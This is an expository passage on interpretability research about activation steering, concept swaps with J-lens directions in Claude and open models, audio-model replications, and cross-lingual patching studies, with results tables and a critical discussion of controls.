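Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?*, tried all three edits on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about sounds. They also tried doubling the strength of the ablation, which reverses the dog component. This changed the answer from "dog" to something else on 53 of 191 recordings, compared with 14 for ordinary ablation. Swapping dog and cat moved the gap between the two scores by similar amounts in both directions, −4.8 on dog recordings and +4.4 on cat recordings. But a stronger swap, with α = 1.5, turned "dog" into "cat" on 93 of 191 recordings and "cat" into "dog" on only 1 of 190.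 A shift in the scores changes the answer only if it exceeds the model's original margin, so the same edit can change many answers or almost none, depending on the size of that margin.

### Which tokens, which layers and for how long

The formulas apply to one activation at one layer and one token, so a researcher has to choose which layers and tokens to edit. Wang and colleagues edited a single token at a single layer. The Anthropic paper swaps concepts at every token position across a band of layers in its reasoning experiments. In other experiments, it edits only part of the prompt, such as the question.

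Fluency depends on which tokens are edited. Turner and colleagues found that edits at later positions in the prompt steered GPT-2-XL more strongly, but that editing the last position reliably broke the syntax. Wang and colleagues got their most consistent results at that same position, the last token before the answer, but their main evidence came from one-word answers, which have little syntax to break.

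Swapping two coordinates at one layer and again at the next largely undoes the first swap. Later layers may also recompute the original concept from the rest of the activation. Researchers can address both problems by clamping the coordinates, which means setting them to fixed values at every edited layer. The Anthropic paper describes several of its swaps as clamped.

Clamping can also stop later layers from rebuilding a concept in the J-space. In the experiment where the model thought of an item and named it, swapping the parts of the concept vectors outside the J-space succeeded in 5% of trials. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run, the rate fell to zero, so the earlier successes had apparently depended on this rebuilding.

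*First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors for all layers at once, found that applying them at every layer helped some models but not others. The same α can also produce edits of very different strengths at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled each edit to the typical length of activations at its layer. In a 2-billion-parameter model, that length rose from about 75 to about 188 between layers 22 and 24, so the steering force rose 2.5-fold, and the output became incoherent.

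### The middle band

Anthropic's researchers placed the middle band of Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. To find these limits, they first compared how the J-lens directions for different tokens relate to one another at each layer. The relationships stay similar within each of three stretches of layers, which are roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch and a short final one.

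The J-lens readouts change at about the same depths. In the early layers, they almost never match the model's next token, and the top word changes from one position to the next about as often as chance would predict. In the middle band, the same word tends to stay on top across neighbouring positions, as expected of a lasting topic. In the last few layers, this persistence fades and the match with the next token rises steeply.

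All these measurements use the J-lens, so a lens that works badly in early layers could produce the same results. A further test therefore did not use it. The test filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' input vectors, in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. An edit in this band therefore changes an activation that already represents one concept rather than a blend.

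The lower limit is still approximate, because the switch sharpened gradually over roughly 21% to 42% of the depth, and the R-lens results suggest that even earlier layers hold usable concepts.

Edits in the band should have large effects because, in the middle layers, the next MLP block amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. In early layers, it amplifies both by nearly the same amount.

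The effect of ablation varies with depth within the band, however. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name the implied country in one case and a different country in the other. Ablating the France direction at 75–92% of the depth made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Ablating it at 38–54% left the model able to name France but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided it. The later direction seems to make the model say the word, while the earlier one seems to carry information the model needs for other purposes.

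*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found a similar shift in four open models answering multiple-choice questions. At half depth, steering favoured the answer's meaning over the option that represented it when the researchers made the vector. At 75% depth and beyond, steering favoured the option. All the vectors had the same length, so the shift was not simply due to stronger edits in later layers.

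In other studies, steering generally works best in the middle layers, with exceptions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried four depths in two small models and found that steering worked best at 50% depth. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better results at 41% depth than at 62.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, perhaps because an earlier edit leaves more layers to process and correct it. That layer was chosen after the results were known, which weakens the evidence.

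The wedding vector worked best much earlier, at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48, and the dog direction much later, at layers 22 and 24 of 28. The best depth evidently depends on the model and the edit. A broad topic can be added in an early layer, whereas an edit meant to change a one-word answer may work best just before the answer. The range of 38–92% describes one model and one kind of direction.

### Angle and length

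Adding a vector usually changes an activation's direction and its length together. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects. They wrote each activation as

*h* = *r*(*cs* + √(1 − *c*²) *u*)

Here *r* is the activation's length and *s* is a concept direction of length 1. The number *c* is the cosine of the angle between *h* and *s*, and *u* is a unit vector for everything at right angles to *s*. An edit can replace *c* with a chosen value γ, multiply the length by a factor β, or do both:

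*h*′ = β*r*(γ*s* + √(1 − γ²) *u*)

The experiments used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and concepts from four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Each direction was a difference of means computed from 256 pairs of examples.

Aparin and Gaintseva used linear probes to show that the information about these concepts lies in the direction of the activation rather than its length. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe reached 92.5% accuracy on the full activations and 92.4% after the researchers rescaled them all to the same length. A probe given only the length scored 53.4%, close to guessing. The pattern held for every model and dataset, including Gemma, whose activations vary widely in length.

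Some recent steering methods turn the activation without changing its length. Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits, each applied at 75% depth and at every token. Three add a multiple of *s* to the activation. The first uses a fixed multiple, the second does the same and then restores the original length, and the third picks the multiple for each token so that the activation's cosine with *s* reaches γ. The other three turn the activation towards *s*. One turns it by a fixed angle, another turns it until its cosine with *s* reaches γ, and the last does the same and then multiplies the length by β.

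The last edit isolates the effect of length. The table gives average results for β = 1, which keeps the original length, and β = 1.2. The perplexity ratio compares the edited model with the unedited one on ordinary encyclopedia text. The task change is in percentage points.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | Perplexity ratio, β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
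| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, letting the activation grow by a fifth nearly halves the increase in perplexity and barely affects the task. Keeping the activation at its original length can therefore hurt fluency when the edit is strong. But a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly damaged. At γ = 0.3, where steering already gives most of its benefit, length makes almost no difference. Avoiding very strong edits therefore matters more than choosing the right length.

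Keeping the length fixed didn't guarantee stability either. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed multiple of *s*, the results were nearly the same whether or not they restored the length afterwards. Turning every activation by a fixed angle also keeps the length, but it did far more damage at high strength. The edits spread the change over tokens differently, which evidently matters too.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little room for other information. At γ = 0.7, the part at right angles to *s* shrinks by up to 29%. The difficulty with this hypothesis is that each block in these models rescales its input before using it, so the next block receives the same input whatever β is. A greater length can matter only by making the additions from later blocks smaller relative to the running total. The benefit may come from damping those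 blocks' response to the edit.

The study didn't test swaps, but the formulas suggest that swaps largely avoid this trade-off. A swap leaves everything outside its two directions at full size, and at α = 1 it barely changes the length if the directions are about equally long.

### Matched controls

A matched control shows whether an effect depends on the chosen direction or only on the size of the edit. When Wang and colleagues added the dog direction to recordings of other sounds, the answer changed from "other" to "dog" in 20 of 180 cases. Adding a vehicle direction of equal length never caused this change, and adding a random direction at right angles to the dog direction caused it once. The change was therefore rare but specific to the dog direction.

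Two vectors of the same length can disrupt a model by different amounts. Turner and colleagues found that a random vector as long as their anger vector changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. With J-lens directions, a random vector of the same length probably tends to have weaker effects of every kind, because the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, as *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows. If a J-lens edit has a larger effect than a random one, that is therefore only weak evidence that the edit worked through the concept.

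*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that a random control can be misleading. It steered models with function vectors, which represent a task such as giving a word's opposite. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, and four other directions of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the effect did not depend on having the right task. The right vector scored 0.54, and three other structured directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A comparison with only a random direction, which scored 0.18, would have made the effect look specific to the task.

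*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used stricter controls to test contrastive activation addition, which extends the 2023 method by averaging over many pairs of examples. It compared the real vectors with random directions of equal length, vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. The third control answers the objection to random directions most directly, because it matches edits by their effect on the model.

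A closely related concept is a demanding control for a swap or an ablation. In the experiment on avoiding "France", the researchers also made an edit of equal size against another country's direction. Failures increased only slightly, far less than when they ablated the France direction. This rules out general damage as the main explanation, and it also shows that disturbing just any country's direction would not have had the same effect.

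## Replacing a concept the model is reasoning with

A language model can answer a two-step question without writing down the result of the first step. For example, it can complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs with "8" without writing "spider". If researchers replace the spider concept inside the model with another animal and the answer changes to match, they have evidence that the model was using that concept.

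In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made such replacements in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features rather than J-lens directions. While tracing multi-step reasoning, they replaced the features for one US state with those for another, and the model named the other state's capital. While tracing rhyme planning, they replaced a rhyme that the model had planned before writing the line. Unlike this method, the J-lens doesn't need a trained dictionary of features, which made it practical to run such swaps in bulk.

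Work on other models suggests that unstated intermediate steps appear before the final answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to questions that link two things through an unnamed third. By layer 5, the unnamed entity had a high probability at the word for the first relation. In later layers, the final answer became more probable at the word for the second relation. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, as it continued "the animal that spins webs has". The spider concept ranked first in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. These readouts don't establish whether the model uses the concepts they show.

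### A chosen sport, a hidden spider and a planned rhyme

The simplest swap changes what a model reports. Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction at every token, the model said "Rugby". They repeated the test in fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals, always choosing a replacement outside the model's ten most likely answers. The swaps reliably moved the replacement towards the top of the model's ranking of answers.

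The rugby swap is weak evidence about reasoning. The J-lens defines the rugby direction by its tendency to make the model output "rugby", so the swap may simply have made the model output that word. The spider example is harder to explain this way, because the ant direction makes the model more likely to output "ant", and the model output "6" instead.

In another example, swapping a concept also changed the word before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The swap had changed the planned rhyme, and the model chose "morning" to suit it.

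In a fourth example, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, then answer with one letter. Both strategies appeared in the prompt, but the J-lens strongly showed only the one that fitted the outcome. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed the choice, from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

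Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found this example particularly convincing. The J-lens showed the strategy at the full stop that ended the prompt, and Nanda sees no good reason for a model to represent "switch" there unless later steps use it to choose a letter. Nanda's review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited.

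### How often the swaps succeed

Anthropic's researchers tested the swap on 50 factual questions, each with one known intermediate concept. They replaced that concept with a random one from the same category and counted a success only if the model's most likely next token became the answer implied by the new concept. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

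This is a strict measure because general damage to the model would rarely produce the implied answer. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have used the intermediate concept but represented it along a somewhat different direction.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether one edit works for many prompts. These included "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". The researchers swapped France for China in the same way each time, at every token and across the same band of layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Since the edit was identical, the answers differed because of how the model used the new concept in each prompt.

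The full version covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four question types for each. Twelve pairs of concepts per question type gave 192 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 of them, and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

Success varied widely by category. At ordinary strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did. The other 34 successes came from 96 month and animal swaps, and the animal swaps rarely worked. In most failures, the model still gave the correct answer for the original concept, so the edit usually had too little effect rather than a damaging one. Failures were concentrated among concepts with a low loading, as the previous section described.

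The claim that many operations can read the same direction is therefore well supported for countries but unsupported for number words. The spider example comes from one of the weaker categories, although the model had to infer the animal in that prompt, whereas these prompts included its name.

### Does the new direction already contain the answer?

The ant direction might overlap with the direction for "6". Swapping spider for ant would then insert part of the answer directly, and we couldn't tell from the result whether the model uses intermediate steps.

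Anthropic's researchers tested this by comparing two swaps at different depths. One exchanged intermediate concepts, such as spider and ant, and the other exchanged answers, such as "8" and "6". The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Both should have taken effect at the same depth if the intermediate swap worked through a hidden piece of the answer, so this suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

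Nanda considers a subtler version of the objection, using a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might get Paris by adding a general direction for "Frenchness" to one for "is a capital city", rather than by going from champagne to France and then to Paris. France and Paris would then share the Frenchness direction, so swapping either could change the answer even though the model never went from France to Paris.

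The France and China test can't rule this out, because a general "Chineseness" would also combine with "capital", "language" or "continent" to give the right answers. Nanda again cites depth as the reason for rejecting the idea in Claude. In the middle band, swapping the intermediate was considerably more effective than swapping the answer. If both swaps worked through Frenchness, they should be about equally effective.

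The same comparison came out differently on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found that swapping the intermediate had some effect on two-step factual questions, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda attributes this to the facts the model could handle, which were too easy and included closely related pairs such as France and Paris. That is plausible, but the evidence for the reply based on depth still comes only from Claude models.

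Arithmetic is a better test, because an answer such as 133 is not a familiar fact about 63. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the J-lens readout, 21 reached the top rank at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

The researchers checked this order without the J-lens. They averaged activations over many prompts in which an intermediate had its true value, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the two averages at a single layer. Changing the first intermediate altered the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, changing the second only at around 79%, and changing the final value only in the last few layers.

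They then swapped J-lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 on the same sum. Each of these swaps made the implied answer the model's top prediction:

| Swap | Calculation after the swap | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two rows are the most informative. Both swaps insert 63, but the model's answer depends on which number 63 replaces. This suggests that the direction for 63 doesn't encode a fixed answer, which should have been the same both times. The difference fits the swap formula, because replacing 21 mainly affects the layers where 21 is active, before the model has doubled it.

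The J-lens missed some steps in the same experiment. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. Swapping the final 7 made the implied answer more likely but did not displace 49. All of this comes from one calculation, but it shows that J-lens directions for numbers can work, so the 48 number-word swaps must have failed for some other reason.

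### The J-space part of a concept and the rest

Swapping J-lens directions doesn't test whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. Anthropic's researchers therefore built a probe for each intermediate concept without the J-lens. For China, they collected prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations from these prompts and subtracted the mean over all the intermediate concepts.

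They then split each probe into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance. They swapped one concept for another on 90 two-step questions, using each part separately.

The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier test in which the model named an item it had chosen. Success means that the new answer ranked first on the two-step questions, or that the new item reached the top five in the naming test.

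| What the swap used | Two-step questions | Naming a chosen item |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder of the vector | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% | 0% |

For two-step questions, the small J-space part worked as well as the J-lens directions. The remainder also had an effect, which was larger than in the naming test. As in that test, later layers can apparently use the remainder to rebuild the new concept in the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

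They conclude that this kind of reasoning relies on the J-space part, but the last row supports a slightly weaker claim. Holding the coordinates fixed stops the new concept from entering the J-space, but it also keeps the original concept there at full strength. If later layers read both parts, the remainder would indicate France while the J-space still indicated China. The 6% rate shows that the J-space part usually prevails when the two conflict, but not that later layers never read the remainder directly.

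A test of the model's own reports gave a similar result. The researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the lightning direction as the model read the question, the model named lightning when it gave its answer, but not earlier in its reply. The J-space parts of concept vectors produced correct reports nearly as often as pure J-lens directions did. The remainders of those vectors produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

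The pattern is reversed in at least one task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped the activations behind a model's decision to accept or reject. Swapping the full activations cut the acceptance rate from 0.467 to zero, and swapping only the part outside the J-space had the same effect. Swapping only the J-space part left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467, whether that part contained 5 J-lens directions or 200.

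At the token in question, the J-lens showed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which suit a commentary on the evidence. The decision evidently depended on something the J-lens could not show. Anthropic's tests all used intermediates that have one-word names, such as China, and ended with the model outputting a related word. Both choices favour the J-space. The result of 61% against 28% may therefore hold for nameable concepts in factual questions but not for every decision a model makes.

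### Why one edit can serve many questions

The France and China swap works only if the parts of the model that retrieve capitals, languages and continents all read "France" from about the same direction. Nanda suggests why training might produce this arrangement. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them will be needed. Many athletes' names might call up "basketball" and many later computations might use it, so sharing one direction for it is efficient, much as programmers give software a single standard interface.

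On this account, which Nanda presents as a best guess, a concept used in only one computation need not be represented along the shared direction, and if it isn't, J-lens swaps should fail. This would explain why some concepts are much easier to swap than others, but nobody has shown that swaps of number words fail for this reason.

Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of sharing in the model's weights. One sign, described in the previous section, is that MLP blocks in the middle band amplify J-lens directions roughly tenfold. The vectors that individual neurons write were amplified about as little as random vectors at every depth, so a direction evidently isn't amplified this much just because the model writes to it.

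The researchers measured amplification by feeding in each vector alone, but a real activation contains many other things that could change the block's response. They therefore also compared each MLP neuron's input weights, which determine what it responds to, with a pool of J-lens directions and an equally large pool of directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a J-lens direction for about 15% of neurons before the middle band and 60–65% within it. Chance would give 50%, so the effect within the band is real but much smaller than the tenfold amplification.

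To reach a question later in the text, a concept also has to move between tokens. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, move it. The researchers scored each head in the middle band on how strongly it amplified J-lens directions and whether it kept them distinct, so that "spider" came out as "spider" rather than as another word. The top 1% of heads stood out clearly on both measures. When the researchers rotated all the J-lens directions together, which preserves the angles between them, they found no comparable set of heads.

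They then silenced the top heads, and compared the effect with that of silencing an equal number of random heads in the same layers:

| Measure | Top J-lens heads silenced | Random heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Tokens at which the model's top prediction changed | 5% | 2% |

The heads therefore matter a good deal for what the J-space contains but only a little for ordinary next-word prediction. Silencing them also cut the rate at which the model reported a planted thought from 54% to 9%, while silencing random heads did not reduce it. These tests make it likely that the same heads carry "France" to a question about continents, but they don't demonstrate it, because they measured reports rather than reasoning.

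Some of this broadcasting follows from the J-lens's bias toward directions with strong and consistent effects, since many components are likely to read from such directions. Ostrow and colleagues add that this bias may not be strong, especially near the output, where the remaining layers change the activation little. Averaging also can't create shared directions in a model that has none. The measurements are therefore more useful as evidence that shared directions exist than as a fair comparison between J-lens directions and others.

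Sharing across tokens is also limited. In *J-space, open models*, a user named Elie reports experiments that an AI agent ran and wrote up almost entirely on its own. They measured how much a small push to an activation affects later tokens in six open models. At most a quarter of the push's immediate effect reached even the next token. In two models tested on longer texts, the effect kept shrinking with distance and showed no sign of levelling off over about 1,500 tokens. Pushes faded slowest in early layers, faster in the middle band and fastest in late layers. These results need confirmation from a more careful study. If they hold, they help to explain why researchers usually apply a swap at every token rather than once.

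### Replications on open-weight and audio models

Nanda's team ran the broadest independent test of the swaps. They fitted a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, wrote new test questions, and measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new answer.

Swapping a chosen item, like soccer for rugby, had a weak effect in the right direction. Swapping an intermediate concept worked in questions asked in another language. On two-step facts, as described above, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Swaps failed in the poetry and arithmetic tests.

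Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes by the team or to a less capable model, and he considers the core claims replicated. That seems fair for the claim that models keep intermediate concepts in a form the J-lens can partly read. It is less well supported for the swaps, because the planned rhyme and the arithmetic, which are among the strongest evidence that swaps redirect reasoning, have not yet worked outside Claude.

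Model size may be part of the reason, since swaps also succeeded less often on Haiku 4.5 than on larger models in the same family. In small models, the J-lens can fail even as a readout, and if it can't find the relevant direction, there is nothing useful to swap. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. Refitting the J-lens on 150 sequences rather than 30 barely changed the result.

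Audio models allow a different kind of test because the concept enters as sound, not as a word. Wang and colleagues, who also ran the dog and cat swaps in the previous section, fitted their J-lens on text alone and then applied it to recordings. At layer 24 of 28, "dog" had a median rank of 55 in the whole vocabulary for recordings of dogs and about 53,000 for other recordings. The dog direction also separated the two groups when the model was asked only to judge loudness, and when it was told to reply "ready" to every recording.

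They also tested whether the model used this one direction to answer several questions, as Claude had with the France direction. They removed it from dog recordings, added it to other recordings, and compared the change in the relevant answer's score with the change from control directions. A positive number means the dog direction moved the score the expected way more than the controls did. The scales differ between tasks, so only the signs can be compared across rows.

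| Task | Removing dog | Adding dog |
|---|---|---|
| Name the species | 0.767 | 1.185 |
| Name the type of sound, such as a bark | 0.119 | 0.214 |
| Describe the sound | 2.502 | 2.432 |
| Say whether it is an animal | −0.117 | −0.180 |

The direction influenced three tasks but had no advantage over the controls in the fourth, possibly because "animal" had a median rank of 1 for dog recordings. The model may have answered that question from "animal" without using "dog". The effect on the type of sound was positive but small. It is the most relevant result to reasoning because the task scored "bark", not the word that the direction promotes.

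The timing also differs from what Anthropic found in Claude, because these edits worked most consistently in late layers, at the last token before the answer. Edits that close to the output may mostly have changed which word the model was about to produce. The audio results are therefore good evidence that the J-lens can find a concept the model has picked up from audio, but weaker evidence that the model reasons with that concept.

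*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) supports the first of these conclusions. It changed the recording but kept the written answer options the same, which separates the effect of the sound from the effect of the options. The signal that depended on the sound appeared in the middle band. Because the experiment changed the input rather than a direction, it provides evidence about what information the activations contain, but not about how the model uses it.

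The cleanest example of replacing an intermediate step comes from models trained on small artificial worlds of objects, people and locations. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) used patching, which copies part of one run's internal state into another. The models had trained only on worlds with four of each kind of entity and were tested on worlds with eight. In 973 of 1,024 cases, the patched models gave the answer implied by the new intermediate state, compared with 4 cases without the patch. Restoring the original state at a later step returned 1,022 of the 1,024 outputs to what they had been.

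Patching replaces a whole state rather than the strengths of two directions, and these models are far simpler than Claude. But the 95% success rate suggests that replacing an intermediate step can be very reliable when researchers know exactly where a model stores it. The 70% rate on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 may therefore partly reflect how well J-lens directions match the directions those models use.

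## Changing the meaning without changing the language, and the reverse

Most of the swaps described so far began and ended in English. In the rugby example, the concept and its English word changed together, so it was hard to tell which the researchers had replaced. Translation separates the two, because the concept of a book can be written as "libro" in Italian or 书 in Chinese, and Italian also has words for other concepts, such as a lemon. An experimenter can therefore try to change either the concept or the language and check whether the other stays the same.

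### Patching one translation into another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this test with patching. They used Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, and two prompts. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a sixth word to translate. In one illustration, the source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The procedure had four steps:

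1. Run the source prompt and store the activation at its last token after every layer.
2. Run the target prompt up to a chosen layer, and replace the activation at its last token with the stored one from the same layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and record the probability of each possible answer: lemon or book, in Chinese or Italian.
4. Repeat this for every layer and for 200 pairs of prompts.

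The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Lemon, in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | Lemon, in Italian | The language |
| 17–31 | Book, in Italian | The language and the concept |

At the layers in the middle row, the source activation already specified Italian but did not yet contain the concept of a book. The later layers then took the concept from the target prompt, where it was still "lemon". So in this model, the output language reaches the last token before the concept does.

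This order does not always hold. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the stage at which only the language changed was less pronounced, which suggests that the two computations overlap more. Dumas and colleagues cite Fierro and colleagues, who found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

This experiment changed the language alone but never the concept alone, because the last token already holds the language by the time it holds the concept. So the researchers patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later ones. They replaced the activation for the French "lemon" with the one for the German "book", while the end of the prompt still specified Chinese as the output language. When the patch began at about layer 15 or earlier, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book". After that layer, the last token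 already held the original word.

### A concept averaged over several languages

These results fit two explanations. The model may represent the concept and the language separately, or it may represent "German book" as a single unit and have a separate translation route for each pair of languages. On the first explanation, one can write

activation = concept part + language part

Under the first explanation, averaging the activations for "book" over several languages leaves the concept part intact and blurs only the language part. Under the second, the average would mix language-specific units, and translation should get worse.

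Dumas and colleagues averaged activations over five source prompts, each with a different pair of languages, and patched the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not, so the gain came from mixing languages. They compare it to a majority vote, in which other languages correct a word that the model maps poorly in one of them. They found the same gain in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B.

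The averaged activation also worked for longer text. When the researchers patched it into a prompt asking for a definition, Llama 2 7B wrote definitions at least comparable to those it gave for the word itself, judged by similarity to dictionary definitions.

One weakness of the translation result is that the five input languages included Chinese, so the average contained the model's activation for the word it had to produce. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this by averaging over as many as 42 language pairs while leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. They also required the whole word to be correct, whereas Dumas and colleagues scored only its first token. In EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, patched translations were at least as accurate as ordinary ones for most language pairs. Tests on 26 saved versions of the model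 showed that this was already true early in training.

However, Körner and colleagues question whether averaging makes the model a better translator. They checked outputs by hand and found that some of the gains came from changes in behaviour. For example, the unpatched model copied the French word "coin", which means "corner", into English. A patch that makes the model translate such words instead of copying them raises its score without showing that it has become more skilled. The evidence that models can use a concept averaged over languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that averaging improves translation.

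Both studies used nouns, and Dumas and colleagues used only nouns for things one can picture. They note that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Such concepts may be harder to separate from their language.

### Exchanging the operation, the word and the language

A question about opposites adds an operation to the concept and the language. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also replaced US states and planned rhymes, asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers then edited each part of the question separately, by replacing one group of learned features with another:

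| Part edited | Features replaced | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym" with "synonym" | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Word | The size of "small" with the heat of "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | The detected language with another | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The replacement features for the operation and the word came from English prompts, but the model still answered French prompts in French and Chinese prompts in Chinese. If the edits had simply inserted English words, the model should have answered in English.

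The operation edit required unnaturally strong activation, though. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed at about four times in all three languages. The three languages also didn't share every feature. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified circuits.

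The features that set the output language also seem to differ from the concept of that language. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" changed answers about a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

### Whether "antonym" is separate from the question's format

If a model stores "antonym" as an abstract relation, it should use the same representation in an English list, a French list and a multiple-choice quiz. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It used seven relations, including antonym, synonym, cause and effect, and singular and plural. Each relation appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

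They built two kinds of vector for each relation, both by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads. The two kinds differ in how the researchers chose the heads:

- For function vectors, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that "house" led to "cold" and "eagle" to "small". They then patched in one head's average output from intact prompts and picked the heads that did most to restore the right answer.
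- For concept vectors, they compared each head's outputs across all pairs of prompts. They picked the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format.

Function vectors come from heads that cause correct answers, and concept vectors come from heads that represent the relation consistently. The two sets of heads lay in similar layers but were mostly different. No head was in the top five of both kinds in any model, and at most four were in the top 20 of both. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice.

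A steering experiment shows what this means for edits. The prompt gave three pairs of opposites, then two English words with their French translations, and then a new word. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B put 49% on the start of the French translation and 2% on "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector. The table shows which token gained most, in percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
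|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

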